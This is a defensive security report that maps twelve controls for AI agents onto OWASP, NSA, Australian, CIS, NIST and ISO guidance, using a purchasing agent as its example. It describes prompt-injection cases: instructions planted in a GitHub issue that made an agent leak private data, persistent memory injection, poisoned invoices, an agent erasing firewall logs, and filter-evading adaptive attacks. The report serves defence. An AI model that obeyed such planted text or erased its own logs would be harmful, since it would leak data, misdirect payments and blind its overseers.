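An agent can obey all its limits and still leak data if one of its software packages is malicious. Velida gives the example of a package that copies every tool result to an outside address while the agent behaves normally and passes its tests.

The basic mechanism is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every package in a product with its version. The company checks the origin of each package before use and searches the list when someone discloses a flaw. NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run their own code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, and a company with a current SBOM can quickly check whether it has an older version.

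OWASP also recommends an AI bill of materials. According to Velida, this adds items such as model versions, prompt templates and tool registrations. Prompts belong there because they can change separately from the code. Biotrackr loads its main instructions from a configuration service when it starts, so anyone who edited them there could alter the agent without the change appearing in the code's history.

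These lists can't be complete. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) notes that agents acquire data and tools while they run, whereas ordinary software acquires its components when developers build or deploy it. The supplier's email is a dependency the agent acquires while running. No one can vet it in advance, so the company has to treat it as untrusted input under control 7.

The joint guidance closely matches this control. It covers verifying that components come from trusted sources and are up to date before including them, keeping a registry of them, and using software bills of materials (SBOMs) in procurement. OWASP is also a close match and recommends automatically rejecting unsigned or unverified components. NSA is a partial match because it gives specific advice on MCP servers but doesn't cover vetting the company that supplies the model. It notes that many popular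 MCP servers no longer have active maintainers and says a company with a code-audit process should apply its strictest version to them.

CIS safeguard 16.5 is a partial match for control 5 because it requires organisations to get components from trusted sources *or* evaluate them for vulnerabilities, while control 5 requires both. In SP 800-53, SR-4 covers origin, SR-5(2) covers assessment before acceptance and RA-5 covers known vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 27001 covers suppliers in A.5.19 and the technology supply chain in A.5.21, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers suppliers in A.10.3.

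For the purchasing agent, the owner should record the rented model's version and ask the supplier for notice of changes. A new version can respond differently to the same email even if nothing else in the system has changed.

### Control 6: authenticated communication between agents

The purchasing agent receives findings from a second agent that reads contracts. If it accepts any message in the right format, an attacker inside the network can impersonate the contract agent and send a message approving a new supplier.

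Mutual TLS prevents this on a direct connection. Both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, whereas in ordinary web traffic only the server does. The connection also protects the content from alteration on the way.

That protection covers only the direct connection, so if the message passes through a queue, the purchasing agent has verified the queue but not the original sender. The contract agent should therefore sign the message itself, and the signed content should include the recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The software around the purchasing agent checks the signature and rejects a message that has expired or whose number has already been used. This stops an attacker from resending a valid approval they have recorded.

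A hostile contract could mislead the contract agent into signing a false statement, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a message is true. NSA therefore recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the company has vetted the tool.

The joint guidance recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny sending a message. Mutual TLS alone doesn't achieve this, because it leaves no separate signature on each message. The guidance also recommends signing authorised commands, and the two recommendations together closely match the row. OWASP recommends mutual authentication and signatures on all messages between agents. It also lists insecure communication between agents as a separate risk, ASI07. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a security vendor's glossary entry on that risk, adds protection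 against replayed messages to the usual defences.

NSA gives detailed advice on signatures, expiry times and replay protection, but only for MCP messages, and agents may communicate in other ways. In SP 800-53, IA-9 covers verifying the sender and SC-8 covers protecting content in transit. CIS safeguard 3.10 requires encrypting sensitive data in transit, which protects the content but may leave the sender unverified. The titles of ISO controls A.5.14, "Information transfer", and A.8.5, "Secure authentication", suggest that they are relevant, though neither title mentions agents.

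### Testing the rows on the GitHub MCP server

GitHub stores software projects in private or public repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work with them. According to NSA, users gave the server's tools blanket permission to act for them, which could include reading and writing across all their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it in a public repository without the user realising.

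An attacker can manipulate an agent without using a malicious tool. In a demonstration that NSA cites, the security firm Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue, a public discussion thread attached to a repository. When a user asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent followed the instructions and published private information.

Control 3 would have limited the harm most. If the task was to review issues in one public repository, the permission list would have contained only that repository, and the request for private content would have failed. Control 2 makes this easier, because a separate account for the agent doesn't need all of its user's access. Short-lived tokens would have helped little, since the attack took place during a normal session. Control 4 would have helped if the owner had approved only read-only functions, because the agent then couldn't have published anything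 through the server.

Control 5 might have caught a malicious tool, but not instructions planted in a GitHub issue. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the GitHub case as a supply-chain risk, OWASP's ASI04, so a team that relied on the category alone would start with supplier checks and could miss the excessive permissions. Control 1 would have helped the company find other agents with the same connection. Control 6 does not apply to an attack on a single agent.

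The case also exposes a weakness in control 3. Some tasks legitimately need to read a private repository and write to a public one. Each action would be on the list, and the leak would come from doing one after the other. The company would need a further rule, such as limiting each task to one repository or blocking writes to public repositories after the agent reads a private one. SP 800-53 covers such rules in AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement".

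The purchasing agent could leak data in the same way if it can read every supplier's quotes and send email. A supplier might send an invoice containing a hidden request for its competitors' prices. Limiting each task to one supplier's records would stop the agent from fetching those prices.

### An existing mapping for delegation between agents

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to delegation, where one agent passes part of a task to another. In its system, ordinary software issues a signed token at each handover, and no agent can pass on more authority than it received. For example, a purchasing agent with no right to edit bank details couldn't give that right to a sub-agent. The joint guidance similarly recommends that agents not delegate without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

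Like the matrix, Patil maps AC-2 to the agent registry, AC-6 to the minimum scope for each subtask and IA-9 to authentication between agents. But his list omits CM-8, the whole supply-chain family (SR) and AC-24, although he set out to include every control relevant to operations such as calling a tool. He uses SA-9, on external services, for the origin of third-party tools, which SR-4 covers more directly. *SP-047* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) maps 33 controls from the same catalogue to agents and includes CM-8, SR-2 and SR-3. A team that copied either list would get a different NIST column from the one in the matrix.

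His OWASP mapping is less safe to reuse because several of his risk names differ from OWASP's. For example, he calls ASI04 "Uncontrolled Autonomy", while OWASP's ASI04 is about the supply chain. His finding of full coverage for nine of the ten risks therefore doesn't apply to OWASP's published list.

The experiments offer some support for control 3. Patil tested the system on 150 attacks and 366 harmless requests. Checking each call against a list of permitted operations blocked 86.7% of the attacks. Using an off-the-shelf language model to check the agent's stated intent blocked 13.3%. Combining the list with a check on outputs blocked every attack, with no false alarms. Patil designed both the system and the test, and several kinds of attack correspond directly to one of his checks, so real attackers would probably do better. Further training on government examples raised the intent check's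 block rate to 88.3%, but it caught only 13% of carefully reworded attacks in a separate test.

### The supplier's email under all six controls

With these controls in place, the fraudulent email could still fool the model, but the bank details would stay the same. If the agent then requested payment, the money would go to the real supplier's account on file, not to the attacker. The company might still pay too early or for goods that hadn't arrived.

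An attacker could instead pose as a new supplier. Entering bank details is a legitimate part of adding a supplier, so control 3 would allow it in that task. The purchasing company should therefore have a person add new suppliers, or use a separate agent and have a person approve its entries. The joint guidance also recommends separate agents for different functions.

In the table below, "with" joins passages that each cover part of a row and together cover all of it. The joint guidance closely matches every row, partly because some rows include ideas taken from it, such as the check at each request.

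| Control | OWASP agent list | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NSA MCP sheet | CIS Controls and guides | NIST SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 (titles only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent inventory and owner | Supports, partial: ASI04, component inventory | Supports, close: registry that determines access | Supports, partial: inventory and network scans | Supports, partial: 5.5 | Supports, partial: CM-8, AC-2 | Supports, partial: A.5.9 |
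| 2. Distinct identity and short-lived credentials | Supports, close: ASI03 | Supports, close: own keys, expiring credentials | (a) Risk only; (b) supports, partial: time-bound signatures | Supports, partial: 5.3, 5.5 | Supports, partial: IA-9 with IA-5 | Supports, partial: A.5.16, A.5.17 |
| 3. Least privilege checked at each action | Supports, close: ASI03 | Supports, close: authorisation verified for each request | Supports, partial: least privilege for MCP processes | Supports, partial: access controls for every tool call | Supports, partial: AC-6 with AC-24 | Supports, partial: A.5.15, A.5.18, A.8.3 |
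| 4. Approved tools | Supports, close: ASI04 | Supports, close: allow-list of tools and versions | Supports, partial: caution with tool discovery | Supports, close: 2.5 and tool allowlisting | Supports, partial: CM-7(5) | Supports, partial: A.8.19 |
| 5. Vetted suppliers and components | Supports, close: ASI04 | Supports, close: components verified before inclusion | Supports, partial: supported and audited MCP servers | Supports, partial: 16.5 | Supports, partial: SR-4 with SR-5(2) and RA-5 | Supports, partial: A.5.19, A.5.21; 42001 A.10.3 |
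| 6. Authenticated communication between agents | Supports, close: ASI04 | Supports, close: mutual TLS and signed commands | Supports, partial: signed MCP messages | Supports, partial: 3.10 | Supports, partial: IA-9 with SC-8 | Supports, partial: A.5.14, A.8.5 |

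## Shared controls on inputs, human approval, containment and monitoring

Controls 7 to 12 apply while the agent is working. They limit what reaches the model, require human approval for the riskiest actions, and help the company notice and undo mistakes. The sources agree less on these controls than on identity and permissions. The widest gap is in memory, where both government documents describe dangers but recommend no safeguard that fits the memory row.

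The OWASP cells in the matrix are now based mainly on LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which restates the remedies in OWASP's agent list and attaches automated checks to them. The matrix should cite OWASP's own risk numbers, such as ASI06, rather than the control codes beside them, which appear to be LatticeFlow's. The CIS and ISO cells are still based on summaries and control titles.

### Control 7: untrusted input

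Because the company's instructions and the supplier's email share one context, this control puts ordinary software between the mailbox and the model. For each email, the software can do the following:

1. It converts the email to plain text, so that small grey type looks like everything else, and rejects anything over a set length.
2. It runs a filter that looks for planted instructions. The filter may be a list of suspicious phrases, a small model trained on known attacks, or both. Suspicious emails go to a person.
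3. It puts markers around the remaining text to label it as untrusted. The company's instructions tell the model to treat marked text as information only.

The label is weak protection if only the model uses it, because the model may ignore it. Other software can use it more reliably. For example, once labelled text enters the context, the gateway can block every change to supplier records until the task ends.

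A stronger design uses two models. The first, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with the supplier number, order number, amount and currency. Software rejects any value of the wrong type. The second model can call tools but receives only the form, so the note about the new bank never reaches it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a similar division into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". An attacker can still supply a false amount, and the design works less well for a complaint or a contract, where the exact wording matters.

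Tool responses need the same treatment as emails. If the supplier database returns a company name 300 words long, something is wrong. NSA recommends checking output length, scanning for banned keywords, applying policy rules and looking for indirect prompt injection. It also recommends checking each call's parameters against expected types, ranges and context. In its example, an attacker alters the "context" parameter sent to a mathematical agent and triggers access to files, although the mathematics looks valid.

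Some platforms don't support such a filter. Every agent on Claude's managed agent service fails LatticeFlow's check for tool output validation because, according to LatticeFlow, the service doesn't support adding it. A company in this position could filter responses inside its own MCP server before the server sends them. LatticeFlow's check on user input is much easier to pass because it looks for instructions telling the agent to distrust what it reads, and one sentence in the prompt could be enough.

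OWASP's ASI01 and the joint guidance, which recommends injection filters and semantic analysis, both closely match the screening half of the row. They only partly match the labelling half. OWASP recommends treating text as untrusted, and the agencies recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions, but a company could do either without labelling each email. NSA's guidance covers only what passes through MCP, though for the purchasing agent that includes the mailbox.

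The CIS cell is relatively weak because the Center for Internet Security covers input sanitisation in its guide on language models, which isn't one of the two guides in the column. Safeguard 16.10, on secure application design, can go in the cell because it includes the principle of never trusting user input. A company that wants CIS's advice on screening prompts should add the language model guide.

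In SP 800-53, SI-10 covers input validation and AC-16 covers attaching security attributes to information. ISO/IEC 27001 has A.8.26, "Application security requirements", and A.5.13, "Labelling of information". A.5.13 is only a partial match for AC-16 because its labels normally show how confidential a document is, and a public web page can contain an attack even if disclosing it is harmless.

### What input filters miss

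Filters do worst against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). They tuned their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

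Patil's trained intent check, which examined what the agent said it would do and not incoming emails, had the same difficulty with reworded attacks.

Someone emailing the purchasing company has a harder job than these researchers because he can't see the filter's verdicts. He may be able to buy the same filter and practise on it, however, and he can send more than one email. Suppose the filter catches 95% of malicious emails, and he sends 20 with different wording. If each has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

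1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A stricter filter also stops more legitimate emails. If 300 supplier emails arrive each day, someone has to check six at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 30 at a rate of 10%.

A filter is still worth having because it stops crude attacks with little effort and its alerts reveal attempted attacks. But the company should set the agent's permissions and payment limits as if the filter weren't there.

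### Control 8: memory and context

An attack that arrives by email can persist in the agent's memory. Suppose the supplier's email also says that its invoices never need approval, and the agent saves this under the supplier's payment terms. A month later, the agent reads the note while handling another invoice. The email filter can't catch it because the text now comes from the company's own memory store.

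OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a real vulnerability of this kind, which Cisco researchers named MemoryTrap. They found that a routine developer workflow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could turn into persistent prompt injection.

To prevent this, the company can stop the model from writing to memory directly. The model proposes an entry, and the memory store's software accepts it only if it comes from an approved origin. For the purchasing agent, the approved origins could be signed contracts and notes entered by purchasing staff. The software saves the origin, the writer, the time and an expiry date with each entry. If the company later learns that someone forged a contract, it can find and delete every entry that came from that contract.

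Summaries can hide an entry's origin. If the agent summarises an email and saves the summary, the store might record the agent as the source. The software must therefore record the email's origin with the summary. OWASP addresses this in ASI06, which recommends that agents not automatically feed their own output back into trusted memory.

According to LatticeFlow, the rest of ASI06 recommends scanning every new memory entry, separating memory by user and subject, keeping snapshots, and deleting unverified entries after a set period. It requires a provenance score or a human-verified tag only for high-impact entries. It is therefore more permissive than the row in letting unverified entries stay for a while. That may suit an agent that learns from thousands of conversations, but the purchasing agent needs to remember so little that the company can keep unverified entries out altogether.

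OWASP's reference implementation for this risk is an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it screens every read and write for signs of prompt injection and uses hashes to detect tampering. The injection detectors have the same weakness as other filters. The hashes can show that an entry has changed, but not whether it was false when first written.

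For the second half of the control, the purchasing agent's software should start a new context for each invoice, containing only the company's instructions, that invoice and the relevant memory entries. Otherwise one supplier's email can influence the next supplier's payment. OWASP puts its remedy for this in ASI03, the entry on identity and privileges, so a reviewer who read only the entry on memory would miss it.

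NSA describes how long-lived or overlapping contexts can leak information between tasks but does not recommend clearing them, so this half of its cell is "risk only". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that inserting data from memory exposes the model to attack. They recommend monitoring the agent's interactions with memory but give no rule for what may enter it.

The Center for Internet Security goes further than either by calling memory a high-sensitivity asset that needs access control, classification, retention and deletion rules, sanitised inputs and validation before use. None of these necessarily requires an approved origin or a new context for each task, so both halves are partial matches.

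Two little-used enhancements in NIST SP 800-53 apply here. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and SI-14(2) covers deleting information when the system no longer needs it. Neither is in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline. The related ISO controls are A.8.10, "Information deletion", in ISO/IEC 27001 and A.7.5, "Data provenance", in ISO/IEC 42001.

### Control 9: human approval

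Approval gives a person a chance to stop an action that every other control has allowed. The company, not the agent, has to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker can send an email saying that the finance director has already approved a payment, and the agent may then skip the approval step. The joint guidance explicitly leaves the decision to designers or operators.

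In the purchasing company, the payment system applies the rule. It compares each request with a fixed table and, if the table requires approval, stores the request without paying. The approver signs in with an account that the agent can't use. Each approval covers one combination of bank account, amount and invoice, so a change to any of them requires a new approval.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe several ways in which approval can fail. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it shows what could go wrong, not how often it does. Three of the failures matter for payments:

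- Too many requests. Reviewers who receive a request for every tool call start clicking "Approve All", and an attacker can wait for a busy period.
- Hidden effects. A button labelled "Update customer record" may conceal a direct change to a production database. With several agents, one approval may start a chain of actions that no single screen shows.
- Unsafe time limits. Some systems carry out a request if nobody responds. An attacker can submit one on Friday with a two-hour limit, and it will run before anyone returns on Monday.

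The last failure is the easiest to fix, because the payment system can reject a request when time runs out. Hidden effects are harder to fix. Auth0's *how to fix five critical ai agent security risks* retells an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. A manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment. Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, recommends a separate approval step outside the agent. That would prove who approved the payment, but the manager could still be relying on the same false explanation.

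Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* quotes OWASP as recommending a plain-language risk summary that the model didn't write. For a payment, software can fill in a fixed template from the company's own records: "This bank account is 4 days old. The company has never paid it." The approver also needs the original invoice.

Two OWASP entries closely match the row. ASI02 covers confirmation of destructive or high-impact actions after a preview, and ASI09 covers misplaced trust in agents. The joint guidance is also a close match, but it goes further by recommending approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Agents that use the same model and read the same email may all make the same mistake, so their votes shouldn't count as independent checks.

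The Center for Internet Security lists mandatory human involvement for high-impact actions, which closely matches the human approval control. NSA's guidance counts as "risk only" because it explains that some MCP software can't enforce approvals but doesn't recommend an approval step.

SP 800-53 control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve actions that the organisation chooses. It requires more approvers than the row does, but an organisation could leave payments off its list, so the match is partial. The closest ISO title is A.5.3, "Segregation of duties".

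### An approval rule for the purchasing agent

The company wants a person to see the dangerous payments without having to see all 200 that the agent requests each day. Its rule uses amount, reversibility and whether the payee is new:

- The amount is the total requested for that payee over seven days, including the current request. Otherwise a dishonest supplier could split one €20,000 invoice into five smaller ones.
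- A payment is reversible if it waits in a batch that the company can cancel until the next morning. An instant transfer is irreversible.
- A payee is new if the company has never paid that bank account, or first paid it within the last 30 days. Counting from the first payment prevents an attacker from adding an account and simply waiting.

All the figures below are illustrative. The company would replace them with counts from its own payment records.

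| Payment request | Requests per day | Approvers needed | Approvals per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Established payee, reversible, up to €5,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Established payee, reversible, over €5,000 and up to €50,000 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Established payee, irreversible, up to €500 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Established payee, irreversible, over €500 and up to €50,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| New payee, up to €50,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
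| Any payee, over €50,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | | 38 |

The system holds 36 payments a day, which need 38 approvals because two of them need two people. At four minutes per approval, this takes about two and a half hours. Checking all 200 payments at the same rate would take more than 13 hours. If the company gave one person an hour to check all 200, each payment would get 18 seconds.

If 38 is still too many, the company could raise the €5,000 limit to €10,000. If that exempts 11 of the 18 payments in the second row, the total falls to 27, but more mid-sized payments will go to established accounts without individual approval. The company can still cancel them overnight, provided someone checks the batch. Dropping approval for small payments to new payees would remove at most eight approvals, but those are the payments most likely to reach an attacker's account.

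Approval can become routine even when the queue is manageable. If one held payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, approvers who see 36 a day will see a fraudulent one about every 11 working weeks, and approving will be correct the rest of the time. The template should therefore put a new account or an unusual amount at the top, where a tired person will notice it.

The rule doesn't settle whether the agent should handle payments at all, on which the sources disagree.

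### Control 10: isolation and resource limits

Isolation limits the damage if an attacker takes over the agent's software as well as its instructions. For example, code in a malicious attachment might exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, then search for the payroll server. The code can't reach that server if the network has no route to it from the agent.

The purchasing company can run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own files and network rules. These rules allow connections only to the model provider and the gateway in front of the company's tools. NSA gives the most specific advice. It recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses and access methods, and names operating-system features that restrict a program, including seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux and Windows AppContainers.

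An allowed connection, such as the agent's email account, can still carry stolen data, so the company also needs control 3's limits on each task.

Resource limits guard against agents overloading a system. In a scenario from the joint guidance, a small flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly plan the same work, and the extra tool calls strain the system. An attacker can cause similar strain with a task designed to consume computing time.

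The software that runs the agent can count time, tool calls and model charges, and stop the task when any total reaches its limit. Processing an invoice might be limited to ten minutes, 40 tool calls and €2 in model charges. Sub-agents' use must count toward the same limits, or the agent could exceed them by creating more sub-agents. Payments to suppliers need a separate daily cap in the payment system, because the €2 limit covers only model charges.

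Stopping a task halfway creates its own risk. If the payment has gone through but the agent hasn't recorded it, retrying the task could pay the invoice twice. NSA notes that MCP doesn't itself ensure that repeating an operation has no further effect. The payment system should use the supplier and invoice number as a unique key and reject any further request with the same key.

OWASP closely matches both halves. ASI02 covers sandboxes and approved network destinations, and ASI08 covers quotas and circuit breakers, which halt activity when something goes wrong. The joint guidance is also a close match, with recommendations on segmentation and interrupting long-running tasks. NSA's advice is only a partial match because it covers MCP components and doesn't require stopping a whole task.

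CIS safeguards 12.2 and 13.4 cover network architecture and filtering between network segments. CIS also warns about "infinite or runaway loops", but its summary gives no limit to stop them. In NIST SP 800-53, SC-7(5) blocks network traffic unless the organisation has allowed it, and SC-6 covers allocating resources by quota or priority. Judging by their titles, the closest ISO controls are A.8.22, "Segregation of networks", and A.8.6, "Capacity management".

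### Control 11: traceable logs

An agent with broad permissions can destroy the record of its actions. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

To prevent this, each connected system should write its own log. When the purchasing agent requests a change, the supplier database records the request and sends a copy to separate storage that the agent's account can't access. The agent's own log is useful for comparison but can't replace this record.

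A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the company should also store the latest hash somewhere else. Write-once storage gives stronger protection because it prevents changes for a set period. Velida acknowledges that administrators can alter the logs of his health-data agent and recommends write-once storage for them.

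OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide to AI security, gives a useful list of contents for a tool-call log. An entry for the purchasing agent could contain:

- the agent's identity and the task number
- the tool, its parameters and the record concerned
- whether a person approved the action
- the result, and a number linking it to related calls by other agents.

The same guide recommends recording the model's stated plan where available, but warns that a model's account of its reasoning is only output and may not describe the computation that produced the action. A sensible plan therefore doesn't prove that the action was safe. A mismatch between the plan and the action is still a reason to investigate, such as when the stated plan is "check invoice" and the next call asks for new bank details.

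Logs can become large and expose sensitive data. A company could store a hash of a document instead of its text, as NSA suggests doing for results where feasible. An investigator could then confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but couldn't reconstruct a missing document from its hash. The purchasing company should keep the original emails that led to payments.

OWASP supports tamper-resistant logs under several entries, including ASI02, ASI08 and ASI10. The joint guidance recommends logging tool use, isolating agents from log storage, and requiring human approval for requests to delete logs. NSA recommends recording every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved, but doesn't say that the agent must be prevented from altering the record.

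CIS safeguard 8.5 covers detailed audit logs, and the CIS summary adds action tracing, but neither rules out the agent changing the logs. SP 800-53 comes close to matching the row with controls on the content of audit records (AU-3), their protection (AU-9) and their generation (AU-12). All three are in NIST's low baseline, so many organisations already have them. The match is still partial because each organisation chooses which events to log and could leave out tool calls. ISO/IEC 27001 covers logging in A.8.15, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers event logs for AI systems in A.6.2.8.

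### Control 12: monitoring, stopping and recovery

A log helps only if someone reads it in time. The monitoring system can start with simple limits, such as three refused requests in an hour or payments at twice the usual daily total. It can also compare the agent's current activity with its normal behaviour. An agent that usually opens one supplier's record per invoice but suddenly opens 50 deserves attention, even if it has permission to open them all.

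Alerting a person may be too slow on its own. If a faulty agent sends a payment every ten seconds, and a manager takes ten minutes to notice the alert and stop it, the agent will have sent 60 payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The purchasing company could suspend payments first and then alert the manager, who decides whether to resume them.

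The stop has to work without the model's cooperation, since a message asking the agent to stop is only more text. For the purchasing agent, one button should trigger these steps:

1. The gateway refuses every new request from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. The identity system cancels their credentials.
3. The payment system holds any payment that hasn't left the bank.
4. The platform stops the running tasks and saves their context and memory for investigators.

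The first step matters because a token may keep working until it expires, even after the identity system stops issuing new ones. OWASP's ASI10 recommends both kill switches and cancelling credentials. It also requires fresh checks of the agent and its components, and human approval, before the agent is restarted, which the row does not.

"Rollback" can mean returning the system to known-good agent behaviour, as the joint guidance recommends, or restoring earlier memory, as ASI06 recommends. Neither would correct a supplier record that the agent has already changed. To undo only that change, the database must save the old value with each change. Restoring last night's backup would also fix the record, but it would erase legitimate changes that other people had made since.

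Money that has left the company can't be restored from a database. The bank may be able to recall a transfer, but the company can't count on that, so the approval rule is stricter for instant payments.

OWASP and the joint guidance closely match the alerting and stopping parts but only partly support recovery. The joint guidance recommends reversibility after a task but doesn't mention the records an agent has changed. NSA recommends connecting MCP logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring but makes no recommendation about an emergency stop or restoring records.

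CIS safeguard 13.1 covers central alerting, 6.2 covers removing access, and 11.2 covers automated backups. Safeguard 11.2 allows backups to be a week apart, which is a long time for a payment system. The corresponding SP 800-53 controls are SI-4(5) on alerts, IR-4(5) on automatically disabling a system, and CP-10(2) on recovering transactions. The corresponding ISO controls are A.8.16, "Monitoring activities", A.5.26, "Response to information security incidents", and A.8.13, "Information backup".

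### The six controls in the matrix

Letters in the table refer to the parts of each control. In the CIS and ISO columns, "nothing found" is based only on the CIS safeguards and summaries and the ISO titles, so a reviewer with the full documents should recheck those cells.

| Control | OWASP agent list | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NSA MCP sheet | CIS Controls and guides | NIST SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 (titles only) |
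|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Untrusted input | (a) Supports, close: ASI01; (b) supports, partial: ASI01 | (a) Supports, close: injection filters; (b) supports, partial: instruction hierarchy | (a) and (b) Supports, partial: tool outputs treated as untrusted | (a) Supports, partial: 16.10; (b) nothing found | (a) Supports, partial: SI-10; (b) supports, partial: AC-16 | (a) Supports, partial: A.8.26; (b) nothing found |
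| 8. Memory and context | (a) Supports, partial: ASI06; (b) supports, close: ASI03 | (a) Risk only: data from memory; (b) nothing found | (a) Nothing found; (b) risk only: context sharing | (a) Supports, partial: sanitisation and validation; (b) supports, partial: retention and deletion rules | (a) Supports, partial: SI-10(5); (b) supports, partial: SI-14(2) | (a) Supports, partial: 42001 A.7.5; (b) supports, partial: A.8.10 |
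| 9. Human approval | Supports, close: ASI02, ASI09 | Supports, close: approval before high-impact actions | Risk only: poor approval workflows | Supports, close: mandatory human involvement | Supports, partial: AC-3(2) | Supports, partial: A.5.3 |
| 10. Isolation and resource limits | (a) Supports, close: ASI02; (b) supports, close: ASI08 | (a) Supports, close: segmentation; (b) supports, close: interruption of long tasks | (a) Supports, partial: outgoing proxy and sandboxes; (b) supports, partial: resource boundaries | (a) Supports, partial: 12.2, 13.4; (b) risk only: runaway loops | (a) Supports, partial: SC-7(5); (b) supports, partial: SC-6 | (a) Supports, partial: A.8.22; (b) supports, partial: A.8.6 |
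| 11. Traceable logs | Supports, close: ASI02, ASI08, ASI10 | Supports, close: tool logs, no write access for agents | Supports, partial: log of every tool call | Supports, partial: 8.5, action tracing | Supports, partial: AU-3 with AU-9 and AU-12 | Supports, partial: A.8.15; 42001 A.6.2.8 |
| 12. Monitoring, stopping and recovery | (a) Supports, close: ASI01; (b) supports, close: ASI10; (c) supports, partial: ASI06 | (a) Supports, close: anomaly alerts; (b) supports, close: interruption during tasks; (c) supports, partial: reversibility | (a) Supports, partial: link to security monitoring; (b) and (c) nothing found | (a) Supports, partial: 13.1; (b) supports, partial: 6.2; (c) supports, partial: 11.2 | (a) Supports, partial: SI-4(5); (b) supports, partial: IR-4(5); (c) supports, partial: CP-10(2) | (a) Supports, partial: A.8.16; (b) supports, partial: A.5.26; (c) supports, partial: A.8.13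 |

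## Where the sources conflict and how to decide

The matrix shows which sources support a control, but it can hide disagreements between them. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners closely matches control 9, under which a person approves high-impact actions. Yet its introduction advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The matrix has no row for this advice because the rows list safeguards, and the advice limits what a company should use an agent for.

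The team should therefore keep a list of conflicts beside the matrix. It can link conflicting passages from two sources directly, using the value "contrary" from NIST's supportive mapping style.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Two passages conflict if no system can follow both, or if one advises against something that the other allows under certain conditions. Most differences between the six columns are not conflicts by this definition.

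Some conflicts are differences of wording. The joint guidance's passage on "rogue agents" covers agents that an attacker has compromised. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned", which is broader. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, applies the word to agents that act without anyone's instructions. Matching these passages by the word "rogue" would merge different problems, so the cell should state what the agent does and why.

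Some sources differ only in detail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends short-lived credentials where possible, while the joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. If jobs are short, credentials that expire on completion satisfy both recommendations. Sources also differ in scope. NSA's sheet doesn't include an emergency stop because it covers only MCP, so the omission doesn't mean NSA opposes one.

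### Whether agents may do sensitive work

The joint guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", but two of its examples of what can go wrong involve agents that approve payments. NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, lists both financial information and health records as sensitive in its own MCP sheet. The purchasing agent is therefore neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, so it falls outside the advice.

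The limit exists mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that small changes in wording can alter evaluation results, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They also consider the security tools and standards immature. They suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

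Other documents give conditions for wider use. NSA wrote its sheet for organisations adopting MCP in "high-stakes or production environments", and recommends separating and explicitly controlling the tools that handle financial information. It also warns that gaps in MCP must be closed before anyone can use it confidently in security-critical settings. CIS says its agents guide covers systems that interact with sensitive data, and calls for mandatory human involvement in high-impact actions.

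The NCSC has now published advice on both sides. It co-wrote the limit in May. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC recommended sandboxes, tight access and human oversight for higher-risk deployments. The August advice is interim and will be replaced by formal guidance. The limit still appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition of the joint guidance last modified on September 10, so it would be wrong to read the August advice as withdrawing it.

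The company should record a real conflict, because the limit says "only". One could also read the limit as a starting point, since the agencies recommend "beginning with" low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access in phases. That reading would explain why the same document has approval rules for high-stakes actions, but those rules could equally be a safeguard for when an agent strays from a low-risk task.

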